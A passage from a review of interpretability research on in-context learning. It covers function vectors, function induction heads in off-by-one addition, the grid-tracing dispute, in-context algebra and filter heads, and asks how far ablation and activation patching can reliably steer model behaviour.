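Ablating a task's detection features substantially reduced the activity of its execution features in all but two tasks. Together with Bakalova and colleagues' results, this makes it plausible that the model detects the task at the outputs, carries that information forward, and then activates the procedure at the final arrow.

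Adding a single execution feature usually helped with one task and had little effect on unrelated ones, which is encouraging for control. However, Kharlapenko and colleagues measured the benefit as a drop in prediction loss, which may not change the model's answer. Recovering 60% of the model's performance also required circuits of about 500 nodes, so the two kinds of feature are only part of the mechanism.

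### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy in larger models, but the two kinds mattered about equally in the smallest model that Yin and Steinhardt tested, which has 70 million parameters. The two kinds are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of each kind had no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%.

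Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads through training in the Pythia models. Induction heads appear after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and gradually change, but the reverse never happened. The model may learn a simple copying mechanism and then replace it with a better one, or some heads may perform both functions, with their induction scores falling as they do more than induction. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the first interpretation, because removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still harms performance a lot. Either way, an engineer who located the important heads in an early version of a model would need to look for them again after further training.

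Some few-shot tasks may not depend much on function vectors. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies prompts in which the model sorts items into two classes, in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. It finds heads that work like induction heads but match earlier items by class instead of by token. Bakalova and colleagues found nothing like this on their five tasks, where swapping the examples or the query for others from the same task hardly changed how well the aggregating heads worked. Disabling function-vector heads therefore may not disable all learning from examples.

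### What an injected vector still depends on

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested how much a function vector contributes to solving a task and how much the rest of the model contributes. The task uses arbitrary words in groups of three. Under the rule ABA, the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The prompt contains some complete groups and one that the model has to finish.

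Earlier research had found a circuit for this task with three stages. Abstraction heads represent the words as variables, roughly "first item" and "second item". Symbolic induction heads continue the pattern of variables. Retrieval heads then find the actual word that belongs in the empty place. Wessel took values from runs with ten examples and patched them into runs with one or none, and separately built a function vector from the ten-example runs. These are the results for ABA in Gemma 2 2B:

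| Examples in the prompt | Intervention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% |
| None | Patch symbolic induction and retrieval heads | 56% |
| None | Add the function vector | 86% |
| None | Add the function vector, ablate retrieval heads | 13% |
| One | None | 17% |
| One | Patch all three stages | 88% |
| Four | None | 93% |
| Ten | None | 99% |

The 1% accuracy is unsurprising, because two words with no examples don't indicate which rule applies. More interestingly, the same two words led to different answers depending on the source of the patch. Patching 16 of the model's 208 heads was enough to select the rule, while patching random heads left accuracy below 1%. The circuit is evidently in place before the model sees any examples, and Wessel argues that examples mainly strengthen the signal passing through it.

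The function vector is more useful in practice than the patches into prompts without examples. Those patches came from runs that contained the same two words along with ten examples, so the model had already worked on that question. The function vector is an average, and Wessel tested it on new words.

But the vector can't replace the whole circuit. Without the retrieval heads, accuracy fell from 86% to 13%, because nothing could turn the rule into a word. Ablating the symbolic induction heads had less effect. Accuracy dropped to 65% for ABA and didn't change for ABB. The vector therefore replaces much of the middle stage but still needs the last one. It also had to be inserted at a suitable layer, and Wessel multiplied it by 25 to get the full effect.

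### Tasks and formats where vectors fail

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues' vectors had little effect on finding synonyms, judging the sentiment of film reviews, naming athletes' sports or changing a first letter to lower case. Nadaf's results with newer models are just as uneven. Nadaf made each vector by subtracting the average residual stream without examples from the average with them, a method researchers also use to steer a model's general behaviour. Accuracy was 82 to 98% for past tenses and 85 to 100% for plurals, but only 3 to 39% for spelling a word backwards. For naming something's category, it was 9% in base Llama-3.1-8B and 90% in base Gemma-2-9B.

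The best predictor was how well the model did without the vector, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. Nadaf concludes that vectors redirect abilities the model already has and don't teach new ones. That seems right, and it limits what they can be used for. The reported accuracies are somewhat inflated, because Nadaf reports the figure for whichever layer and strength worked best.

A vector can also work for one part of a problem but not another. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for identifying the word that marks a negation reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in the newer Qwen3-4B. A vector for resolving the negation was harder to build.

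Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a reason for some of the failures. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single example, blended from all the examples in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer that learns linear rules, the prediction for a query x from n examples is, up to a constant,

ŷ = (1/n) · [y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + … + yₙ(xₙ·x)]

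With only one example, this becomes y₁(x₁·x). The output is then a multiple of y₁ for every query, which is too rigid for many rules. Dong and colleagues predicted that a single vector would fail on certain tasks where the mapping runs in both directions, and confirmed this in real language models. Injecting several vectors into a few-shot prompt improved results across a range of tasks.

The limit can't be strict in real models, because they are not linear. Antonym pairs also work in both directions, yet the antonym vector gets nearly half of them right. Still, the conjecture suggests why a vector might lose information that the full set of examples contains.

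Changes of wording cause fewer problems than changes of task. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other prompt layouts, and without examples their vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. For Nadaf's most successful tasks, using a vector with a different wording lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points. Larger changes of format may cause more trouble. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. Each might still work in the other format, since the angle between two vectors barely predicted whether they would transfer in Nadaf's work. But a vector's representation of a concept depends partly on the format, so each new format needs its own test.

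### Combining vectors

If vectors behaved like reusable program parts, one could build a vector for a new task out of old ones. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the model should answer "Paris", the capital of the last country. They made the vector by arithmetic:

capital of the last = copy the last + capital of the first − copy the first

The subtraction should remove "first" and "copy", leaving "last" and "capital". They did the same for seven other tasks. In GPT-J, they compared the sums with ordinary ten-example prompts and with vectors built directly from examples of the combined task.

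| Task on the last item in a list | Ten examples | Direct vector | Summed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Name the company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
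| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |

The sum beat a prompt with ten examples on three of the eight tasks, by a wide margin on capitals. This is the best evidence that a vector can do more than imitate a prompt. Todd and colleagues suggest that choosing an item and transforming it may be separate operations, which would explain why they can be recombined. But the plural and past-tense results are poor, even though GPT-J handles both tasks well from examples. The method also provides no way to predict which sums will work.

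### Vectors compared with prompts

For single tasks, ordinary examples usually work better than function vectors. Hendel and colleagues' vectors lost 10 to 20% of few-shot accuracy. In Wessel's experiment, the function vector reached 86%, while showing the model four examples gave 93%. When Yin and Steinhardt added function vectors to prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, most models recovered most of the accuracy they had with proper examples, but Pythia 2.8B did not.

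Function vectors compare more favourably with written instructions. Nadaf's prompts all named the task, as in "The opposite of X is", so the results without a vector already show what a short instruction achieves. Adding the vector raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of that gain comes from choosing the best layer and strength afterwards, and a more detailed instruction might have closed part of the gap. An instruction might also be enough for Todd and colleagues' list tasks, and "Name the capital of the last country" is easier to write than a sum of three vectors.

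The remaining advantage is that a vector can save computation. Once someone has computed it, the model no longer has to process ten examples with every question, which could add up over millions of questions. But the user needs access to the model's internal values and must find settings that work, and some methods need a fair amount of data for that tuning alone. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) compares five ways of making task vectors, and one of them uses 32 labelled examples per task just to choose the layers, although a user with that many examples could put ten of them in the prompt instead.

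## Off-by-one addition and other tasks the model has not seen

Antonyms, capitals and plurals appear many times in a model's training data, and a function vector for one of them mostly reactivates something the model has already learned. The examples in a prompt can also follow a rule that the training data rarely or never contained. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) studies one such rule, called off-by-one addition. The prompt gives 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 as examples, then asks for 3+3. The model answers 6 if it does ordinary addition and 7 if it also adds the extra 1.

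They tried this on six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The answers to the test sums appeared nowhere in the examples, so copying could not help. All six learned the rule to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples.

### How the model picks up the extra step

Ye and colleagues did most of their analysis on Gemma-2 9B, which has 672 attention heads. For each sum they wrote two prompts, one with ordinary examples (1+1=2) and one with off-by-one examples. They then used path patching to put values from the ordinary run into the off-by-one run, looking for heads that moved the model's preference from 7 back towards 6. One head in layer 39 moved it 27% of the way by itself. The search ended with 18 heads in three groups:

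1. Eight previous-token heads act on the answers in the examples. By the time the model reaches the "=" in "1+1=3", its early layers have computed 2, and the residual stream there favours 2 as the next token. The next token is actually 3. At the position of that 3, these heads attend back to the "=" and record the mismatch in the stream.
2. Six function induction heads act at the final "=", after "3+3". They attend to the answers in the earlier examples, pick up the recorded mismatch and write a signal for "+1" into the stream.
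3. Four consolidation heads, in the last two layers, attend mainly to the position they are at. They seem to settle the balance between the two candidate answers. Taken together they favour the ordinary sum, which works against the "+1", and Ye and colleagues concede that they don't fully understand why these heads exist.

The first two groups are arranged like the two parts of an ordinary induction circuit. An induction head retrieves a token that occurred earlier, but this circuit retrieves an operation and applies it to a new number, so Ye and colleagues call the mechanism function induction.

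They also checked the order of the two steps by applying the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The predictions for the two prompts differ noticeably only after layer 25 of 42. This is consistent with the model adding normally first and making the adjustment late.

The account has gaps. One of the six function induction heads is in layer 25, but the earliest of the listed previous-token heads is in layer 29, so the layer 25 head must get its information some other way. The circuit is also incomplete. When Ye and colleagues ran it without the model's other heads, it recovered 78.4% of the difference between the two prompts, but the ordinary answer's logit was still higher than the off-by-one answer's, by 0.56 on average. In the full model, the off-by-one answer's logit was higher by 1.26. Adding six more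 heads to the circuit raised the recovery to 89%, just enough to make the off-by-one answer's logit higher on average.

### Switching the rule off

Removing the rule worked much better than isolating it. With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma-2 9B got 86% of off-by-one sums right. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with those the same heads produced on the ordinary-addition prompt. Off-by-one accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six randomly chosen heads had little effect.

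The substitute values came from a run in which the model was about to give the ordinary answer, so they might have carried that answer. To check, Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with the heads set to zero, and again with the heads set to their average output on 100 ordinary sums, and got the same result both times. This makes the intervention much easier to use than the repair of Colored Objects in GPT-2, because one can zero a head without a second prompt and without knowing the right answer.

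Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B also have function induction heads. The same kind of search found between three and seven in each model, and all three models went back to ordinary addition when the researchers ablated these heads. The heads are in different places in each model. In Llama-2, they are in quite different layers from the heads that carry function vectors, and the two sets do not overlap. Ye and colleagues suspect that function induction heads are a special case of the same mechanism, used when the extra step comes late in the computation.

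### Nine heads that each write part of "+1"

Ablation shows that the model needs these heads, but it doesn't show what they contribute. To find out, Ye and colleagues took each head's output from an off-by-one prompt and added it to the residual stream in a much simpler prompt, such as "2=2" followed by "3=", where the model would normally answer 3. They repeated this for every digit from 0 to 9 and recorded which answers became more or less likely. They also tested three more heads whose effects had been too weak for the original list.

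Each of the nine heads had its own pattern. For a starting digit x:

- one head in layer 39 raises the logit of x + 1
- one in layer 32 raises the logits of all digits greater than x
- one in layer 28 lowers the logit of x − 1
- one in layer 24 lowers the logit of x itself.

The sum of all nine outputs favours x + 1, so the "+1" is spread over several heads. Someone who found only the strongest head would understand just part of the rule.

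The experiment also tests the harder direction, by adding the rule to a prompt that contains no example of it. However, Ye and colleagues report only changes in logits, not how often the model's answer changed.

The patterns change when the examples use a different offset, such as adding 2 or subtracting 1. A head in layer 25 contributes most when the offset is 2 or −2, but with an offset of 1 or −1 it still helps by suppressing the unadjusted sum. Other heads suppress the unadjusted sum at every offset. The heads carry whichever shift the examples demonstrate, so there is no separate head for each offset that an engineer could turn on or off.

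### The same heads in ciphers, quizzes and base 8

If the heads carry shifts in general, removing them should disrupt other tasks that involve one. Ye and colleagues tested this on four kinds of task, using the heads they had already found and without a new search:

- off-by-k addition, where the examples add a different number to the sum, such as 2
- multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public test of academic subjects, where the examples shift each answer by one letter, so that B becomes C
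- the Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet
- addition in base 8.

In all four cases, ablating the six heads greatly reduced accuracy on the altered task and pushed the model back towards the ordinary one. But accuracy was still 12% on the shifted questions about government and politics, and 36% on a cipher with a shift of two letters. Ablating the three weaker heads as well brought both figures to about 0%. Those three heads may be more specialised in letters than in numbers.

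Base 8 is the most revealing of the four because its rule isn't simply a shift. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, so 25+16 is 43 instead of the ordinary 41. For two-digit sums like those in the test, the base-8 answer looks the same as the ordinary answer if the units digits add up to 7 or less, and otherwise looks 2 higher. A model could therefore get some of these sums right by adding normally and sometimes adding 2 to the result.

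Ye and colleagues tested Gemma-2 9B on 100 prompts of each kind, each with 32 examples:

| Units digits add up to | Example | Correct, full model | Ordinary answer, full model | Ordinary answer, six heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or less | 60+16=76 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| 8 or 9 | 13+35=50 | 16% | 68% | 100% |
| 10 or more | 25+16=43 | 14% | 83% | 100% |

The model rarely makes the adjustment when a sum requires it, and occasionally makes one when none is needed. It can infer "add 2" to some extent, but it can't reliably infer when to apply it. Most of its correct answers are for sums that come out the same in base 8 and base 10. Overall accuracy alone would therefore suggest an ability the model mostly lacks, and Ye and colleagues suggest using interpretability alongside ordinary evaluation for this reason.

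### What this control amounts to

The ablation removes a rule the model has just learned from its prompt and leaves the underlying skill intact, at least for addition. But it is not very selective, because the model uses the same heads for every shift that Ye and colleagues tried. Other researchers had suggested zeroing similar heads to stop models from repeating false answers given in a prompt. Ye and colleagues warn that this could damage useful abilities, since the heads also help with ciphers and base 8. All of their tasks were synthetic or algorithmic, so the effect on ordinary writing or conversation is unknown.

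It is also unclear when anyone would need the switch, since someone who controls the prompt can leave out the misleading examples. The switch would be more useful if other people supplied the examples, but then it should be compared with a written instruction to add normally, which the experiments don't include.

Gemma-2 9B could already infer the extra step, and the interventions removed that step or carried its output into another prompt. They did not give any model an ability it lacked. The mechanism is poorly developed in Llama-2 7B, which got only 6% of single-digit off-by-one sums right. The combined signal from its heads was closer to "+2" than to "+1", which explains the failure, but Ye and colleagues did not repair it.

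The researchers tried to create the mechanism by training small three-layer transformers from scratch, but failed. A model trained on equal amounts of ordinary and off-by-one addition scored 53.7% on the first and 42.3% on the second, about what it would score if it could do both tasks but couldn't use the examples to select the right one. Another model was trained on ordinary and off-by-two addition. It did badly on both but scored 75.7% on off-by-one addition, which was not in its training data, apparently because it had learned an offset halfway between the two.

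### The grid-tracing dispute

Ye and colleagues designed their task so that copying could not solve it, but copying is enough for many other tasks that look new. Researchers disagree about whether it explains the results of one such task, grid tracing. In *ICLR* ("In-Context Learning of Representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk over the grid, moving one square at a time, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the sequence of words. After enough steps, the model began to predict words that were next to the current one on the grid.

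Its internal values changed too. Park and colleagues averaged the model's vectors for each word over the most recent part of the text and plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk got longer, the plot came to look like the grid. They measured the fit by adding up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², over all neighbouring pairs i, j

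This quantity reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid and that this allows it to do the task.

They considered the possibility that the model only repeats pairs of words it has already seen. With n words, the chance that a given word has appeared after l steps is roughly

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

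Llama's accuracy didn't follow this curve, which is what we would expect from a model that succeeds once it has seen a word. The curve for a model that needs to see the word twice didn't fit either. But this only rules out an idealised copier, because real induction heads may not be fully effective after seeing a word once or twice.

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying is enough. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours on the grid, so if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, "bird" is a valid prediction after the next "apple". Ablating the strongest induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B substantially reduced accuracy, and ablating the strongest previous-token heads stopped accuracy from improving with more context. Ablating 32 random heads made little difference.

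The grid pattern could be a side effect of previous-token heads, which add information about each word's predecessor to its vector. In this task the predecessor is always a neighbour on the grid, so each word's vector, averaged over many occurrences, becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours. Arditi demonstrated this with 16 random vectors that had no structure. Mixing each one with its neighbours once was enough to make the grid appear in the plot. This doesn't explain why the pattern takes so long to appear in the real model, where previous-token heads are active from the start.

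The most informative result for control came from ablating 32 induction heads, which sharply reduced accuracy but left the grid pattern intact. Anyone who used the plot to check whether the model could still do the task would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Park and colleagues have some causal evidence for their view. They moved the vector of the current word to the position of another word in the plot. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time when they adjusted two directions and 68% when they adjusted three, compared with 17% without the intervention. They call this a partial explanation. The result doesn't settle the dispute, because moving one word's vector towards another's could also change which word an induction head looks for.

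*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence against pure copying. In one test, each of the 16 grid positions stood for a group of four related words, and the model received a random word from the group at each step. Some pairs of words from neighbouring groups never appeared in the context. Gemma-2 27B still favoured these missing pairs, though less strongly than pairs that did appear, and it couldn't have done so by repeating exact pairs. However, the words within a group were similar in meaning, so heads that match words by category might also explain the result. Hosseini and colleagues didn't intervene on the model to test this.

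### Whether the model uses its map

A model may form a map of the grid without being able to use it for another task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave models a random walk followed by examples of a rule such as "move two squares down", expressed only as pairs of words. To apply the rule to a new word, a model has to know where the words are, and can't succeed by repeating pairs from the walk. Open models of up to 27 billion parameters got about 40% right on a four-by-four grid and generally did poorly on the other tests, even though the grid was present in their internal values. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task perfectly when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the problem.

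Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), one of whom worked on the original grid-tracing study, later found a way to get models to use the map. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, they put complete worked demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, rule examples and answer, with the words in different places, so the model couldn't copy the answer from a demonstration. Performance improved in nine models from seven families.

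Matsutani and colleagues could read the grid from the model's internal values about equally well with and without demonstrations, so the demonstrations didn't improve the model's map of the grid. But the directions that encoded the grid shifted as the number of demonstrations grew, and a linear readout trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them. Erasing the grid information also hurt performance more, relative to erasing random directions, when the prompt included demonstrations, so the model had evidently started to use that information.

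These results conflict less than they seem to. Induction heads are probably enough to continue a walk, while moving two squares requires something more like a map, which models may use for some prompts but not others. Intervening on the map may therefore change the model's output for one prompt but not another, and directions found with one kind of prompt may be wrong for a different kind.

### Symbols with no fixed meaning

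Off-by-one addition still relies on what the model has already learned about numbers. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed that reliance by training small transformers on symbols whose meanings change from one sequence to the next. Each sequence consists of facts such as "ab = c", drawn from mathematical groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two to get an element of the same set, like adding hours on a clock. Since the researchers assigned the symbols at random for each sequence, the model could learn what "a" meant only from the other facts in that sequence.

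Their main model has four layers with eight heads each. Given enough facts, it was almost always right, including on questions it couldn't answer by copying and on groups of eight elements that it had not trained on. Todd and colleagues identified three methods besides repeating a fact exactly:

- Reversed copying. If the sequence contains "ab = c", the model answers "ba" with c. This is wrong in some groups, but often works.
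- Recognising the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. One head raises the logits of both symbols in the question, and another lowers that of the identity, which leaves the other symbol as the answer.
- Elimination. Suppose a group has only the elements a, b and c, and the sequence shows "aa = b" and "ac = a". Combining a with different elements always gives different results, so "ab" can only be c.

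The model was much weaker at chaining several facts together, with about 60% accuracy on questions designed to require it. This skill also appeared last in training, after copying, identity recognition and elimination.

Because the model is so small, the researchers could control these methods quite closely. They found a direction that separates questions involving the identity from other questions. Pushing the model along this direction on an ordinary question made it treat the question only partly as an identity question, leaving the two symbols in the question with nearly equal logits. To get a clear answer, the researchers also had to insert a false fact indicating that one symbol was the identity. Pushing in the opposite direction was more practical because it restored the correct answer when a false identity fact had caused an error.

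For elimination, they trained a 16-dimensional subspace to represent the set of possible answers. When they swapped its contents between two sequences, the model gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. This strongly supports their explanation, although they found the subspace using 2,000 pairs of sequences for which they already knew what the answer should become.

Even in this model, the methods share parts. The head that lowers the logit of the identity also does nearly all of the copying, and it copies wrong answers as readily as right ones. Ablating it to stop the model from repeating false facts would therefore probably damage identity recognition too.

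## Moving a search criterion from one list to another

The algebra study used tiny transformers, but Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) made a similar swap in Llama-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, they studied how the model picks an item out of a list. A typical prompt lists a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, asks for the fruit, and ends with "Answer:". When they moved the model's test for "fruit" from one prompt into another that asked for a vehicle, the model picked the fruit instead.

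Programmers call this kind of selection "filtering" and the test a "predicate", so Sen Sharma and colleagues named the attention heads that do the filtering "filter heads".

### How a filter head picks an item

In a filter head, the query at the final colon encodes the predicate, and the key at each item contains information about what the item is. When the predicate is "is a fruit", the query matches the key at "Peach" better than the keys at the other items. The head attends to "Peach" and carries information about it to the colon, where the model produces its answer.

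To move the predicate, the researchers run a source prompt that asks for the fruit among a cherry, a knife, some pants and an ambulance, and save the head's query at the colon. They then run a destination prompt that asks for the vehicle among a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone. The head normally attends to "Scooter", but when the saved query replaces its own, it attends to "Peach".

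The saved query can't point to a word from the first list, because the two lists share no items. To rule out the possibility that it encodes "something like a cherry" instead of "a fruit", Sen Sharma and colleagues used source prompts whose lists contained no correct answer, and the transfer still worked in 80% of cases. They also tested the keys. After patching the query, they swapped the keys of the target item and an unrelated one, and the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time, as expected if the keys describe the items.

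A function vector adds a task to the residual stream, whereas this patch only changes which tokens certain heads attend to. The two methods also involve mostly different heads. Only 7 of the 79 filter heads in Llama-70B are among its top 79 function-vector heads, and patching the queries of the function-vector heads almost never transferred the predicate.

### Choosing the heads as a group

Patching one head at a time gives a rough idea of which heads matter. Patching the strongest, in layer 35, raised the target item's logit by 3.5 on average, the next by 1.4, and most others by less than 0.1. But patching a single head was often not enough to change the answer, because the other filter heads still held the original predicate and backup mechanisms could counteract the patch.

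Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore selected the heads jointly. They gave each head in the model a mask value m, which is 1 if the head gets the source query and 0 if it keeps its own:

new query = m · source query + (1 − m) · destination query

They learned all the mask values together from 1,024 examples by minimising

−(target item's logit) + (average logit of the other items) + λ · (sum of the mask values)

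The first two terms favour masks that make the model choose the target, and the third penalises each extra head. Setting λ to 0.02 left 79 heads, under 2% of the total and mostly in the middle layers. Choosing the same number of heads by their attention patterns or individual effects worked less well.

They then measured how often the transfer succeeds:

causality = pairs in which the target is the most probable item / all pairs tested

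The target is the item in the destination list that passes the source prompt's test. Most scores come from 512 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly without intervention. The score compares only the items in the list, so it doesn't measure how likely the model was to write something else.

For object categories, the score was 0.863 with filter heads and zero with random heads. The saved query also carries some information about where the answer was in the source list, which occasionally made the model pick the item in the same place. Averaging the queries from several copies of the source prompt, each with the answer in a different place, raised the scores, including the 0.863, by 7 to 10 points.

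### Other criteria, languages and tasks

The researchers used object categories to find the heads, then tested the same heads on other criteria. They repeated the main experiments in Gemma-27B. In some runs, they preceded the list with an instruction to recall the relevant facts, such as each person's nationality.

| Criterion | Llama-70B | Llama-70B, with reminder | Gemma-27B | Gemma-27B, with reminder |
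|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | – | 0.824 | – |
| Profession | 0.836 | – | 0.770 | – |
| Nationality | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.305 | 0.404 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.670 | 0.410 | 0.455 |
| Rhyme | 0.041 | – | 0.018 | 0.037 |

Llama-70B answers 99% of the nationality questions correctly when asked in the normal way, so the middling scores for nationality aren't due to missing knowledge. A filter head can only match information already in an item's key, and the improvement with a reminder suggests that a person's nationality is often not there by default. Moving a rhyme criterion fails almost completely, and the heads showed no clear filtering pattern on tasks about letter counts or alphabetical order, so they seem to work on meaning rather than sound or spelling.

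The score changed little with longer lists and was still close to 0.8 with seven wrong items. Predicates can also be combined by adding their queries. In 65% of cases, the sum of the "fruit" and "vehicle" queries made the model pick the one item that was either a fruit or a vehicle.

Changing the language or layout also did little harm in either model. In Gemma-27B, the researchers moved predicates between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and every language pair scored between 0.76 and 0.85. Moving a predicate from a single-line list to a bulleted one gave a score of 0.805.

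Transfer between tasks was less even. Four of the six tasks involve selecting an item: the only match, the letter of the match in a multiple-choice question, the first match, or the last. Heads found on one of these tasks generally scored at least 0.7 on the others, except those found on multiple choice. But predicates saved from "first" and "last" prompts transferred poorly to other tasks, perhaps because the query mixes the search criterion ("fruit") with the position ("first").

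The other two tasks are counting the matches and checking whether there are any. The heads from the selection tasks failed on counting, though the counting heads partly worked for selection. For checking presence, even the heads found on that task scored badly. An ablation gave a similar picture. The researchers stopped each task's heads from attending to anything but the start of the text at the final token, using questions that the model had answered correctly:

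| Task | Heads ablated | Accuracy | Accuracy with random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the match | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select its letter | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check for a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

So the model depends on filter heads for selecting, but it can count or check presence largely without them.

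In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, another team (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) later used much the same procedure to find filter heads in two smaller models from different developers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, corresponded to a single direction in query-key space. Swapping two items' keys along these directions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, so the heads also use some information that the five directions don't capture.

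Success on this scale is not typical. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for attention heads that carry operations such as adding times, in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some heads passed the usual tests: removing them hurt the task, the task could be identified from their values, and restoring those values repaired much of the damage. But none of the tested heads cleanly transferred its operation to another prompt. In one case, patching from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. Patching from a prompt that also used subtraction raised it by 1.34, so the patch was moving general context rather than the addition operation.

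This objection is weaker against the filter-head results, because the model switches to an item that only the transferred predicate would select. How researchers choose the heads may also matter. Quirke chose heads whose removal did damage, while Sen Sharma and colleagues used a mask to search directly for heads that transfer.

As with function vectors, people can use a saved predicate without knowing the answer beforehand. But if they can edit the prompt, asking for the object there works better, and Llama-70B then picks the right one 99% of the time.

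### When the question comes before the list

All the successful transfers above used prompts with the question after the list. When the question came first in both prompts, Llama-70B's score fell almost to zero, and Gemma-27B's fell from 0.824 to 0.055.

A transformer's vector at any position can depend only on that token and earlier ones. If the question comes last, the model processes an item such as "Peach" before it has any information about what to look for, so it has to search the list at the end. If the question comes first, the model can check each item as it reads it and store the result in the item's own vector. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) describes the same restriction in multiple-choice questions about a passage. When the options come before the passage, their vectors can't contain information from the passage, but repeating the options afterwards avoids this.

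Sen Sharma and colleagues call the stored result a flag, and they tested for it in two ways. First, they erased it by replacing the vectors at each item with the vectors for the same word in a neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% on question-first prompts but stayed at 96% on question-last prompts.

They then moved the flag to a different item. Suppose the list contains a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife. The researchers took the vectors for "Monkey" from a prompt that asked for an animal, and those for every other item from prompts asking for something that item was not. Only the monkey now had a flag. On question-first prompts, the model picked the monkey even though the question asked for something else. On question-last prompts, the swap had almost no effect. (Each run also included a patch at the last two tokens, and the monkey won when that patch was in an early layer.)

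The two routes can operate at the same time. When the researchers patched a predicate from a question-last prompt into a question-first one in Gemma-27B, it still determined the choice 41% of the time. The filter heads therefore keep some influence when the question comes first, but the flags usually determine the choice.

This is a serious problem for control. An engineer might test the query patch on hundreds of question-last prompts, find that it works 86% of the time, and then see it fail almost completely when users put the question first. The engineer couldn't predict this failure from the model's accuracy, since Llama-70B gets 99.3% right in both orders. Ablating the filter heads would probably also hurt performance less on question-first prompts, though the ablation results don't cover them. Reliable control would require acting on both the final query and the items' vectors.

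Like filtering, finding the right box can work in several ways when a prompt says which object is in which box. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three. A model can use the pair's position in the list, the object's name, or a pointer that leads back to the answer itself. Lee and colleagues located the first two in the queries and keys of several attention heads. Changing either one moved some of the attention to a different box, and changing both moved most of it. So control can still be possible when a model has several routes, but an engineer has to find them.

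### Backup mechanisms

The flags operate whether or not anyone intervenes. Other backups, like GPT-2's backup name movers, take effect only when the usual mechanism is removed, so a researcher who observes only the intact model can miss them.

Some of this compensation doesn't need a spare mechanism. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced part of it to two of GPT-2 small's negative mover heads. After researchers disable the name movers, these two heads attend less to the right name and therefore lower its logit less, which accounts for 39% of the recovery. Backup heads instead attend more to the name and copy it.

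*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one whole attention layer is ablated, another layer changes its contribution to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and could have trained it to compensate for such losses. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) then found that models compensate for the loss of single heads on ordinary text, by amounts that vary between heads.

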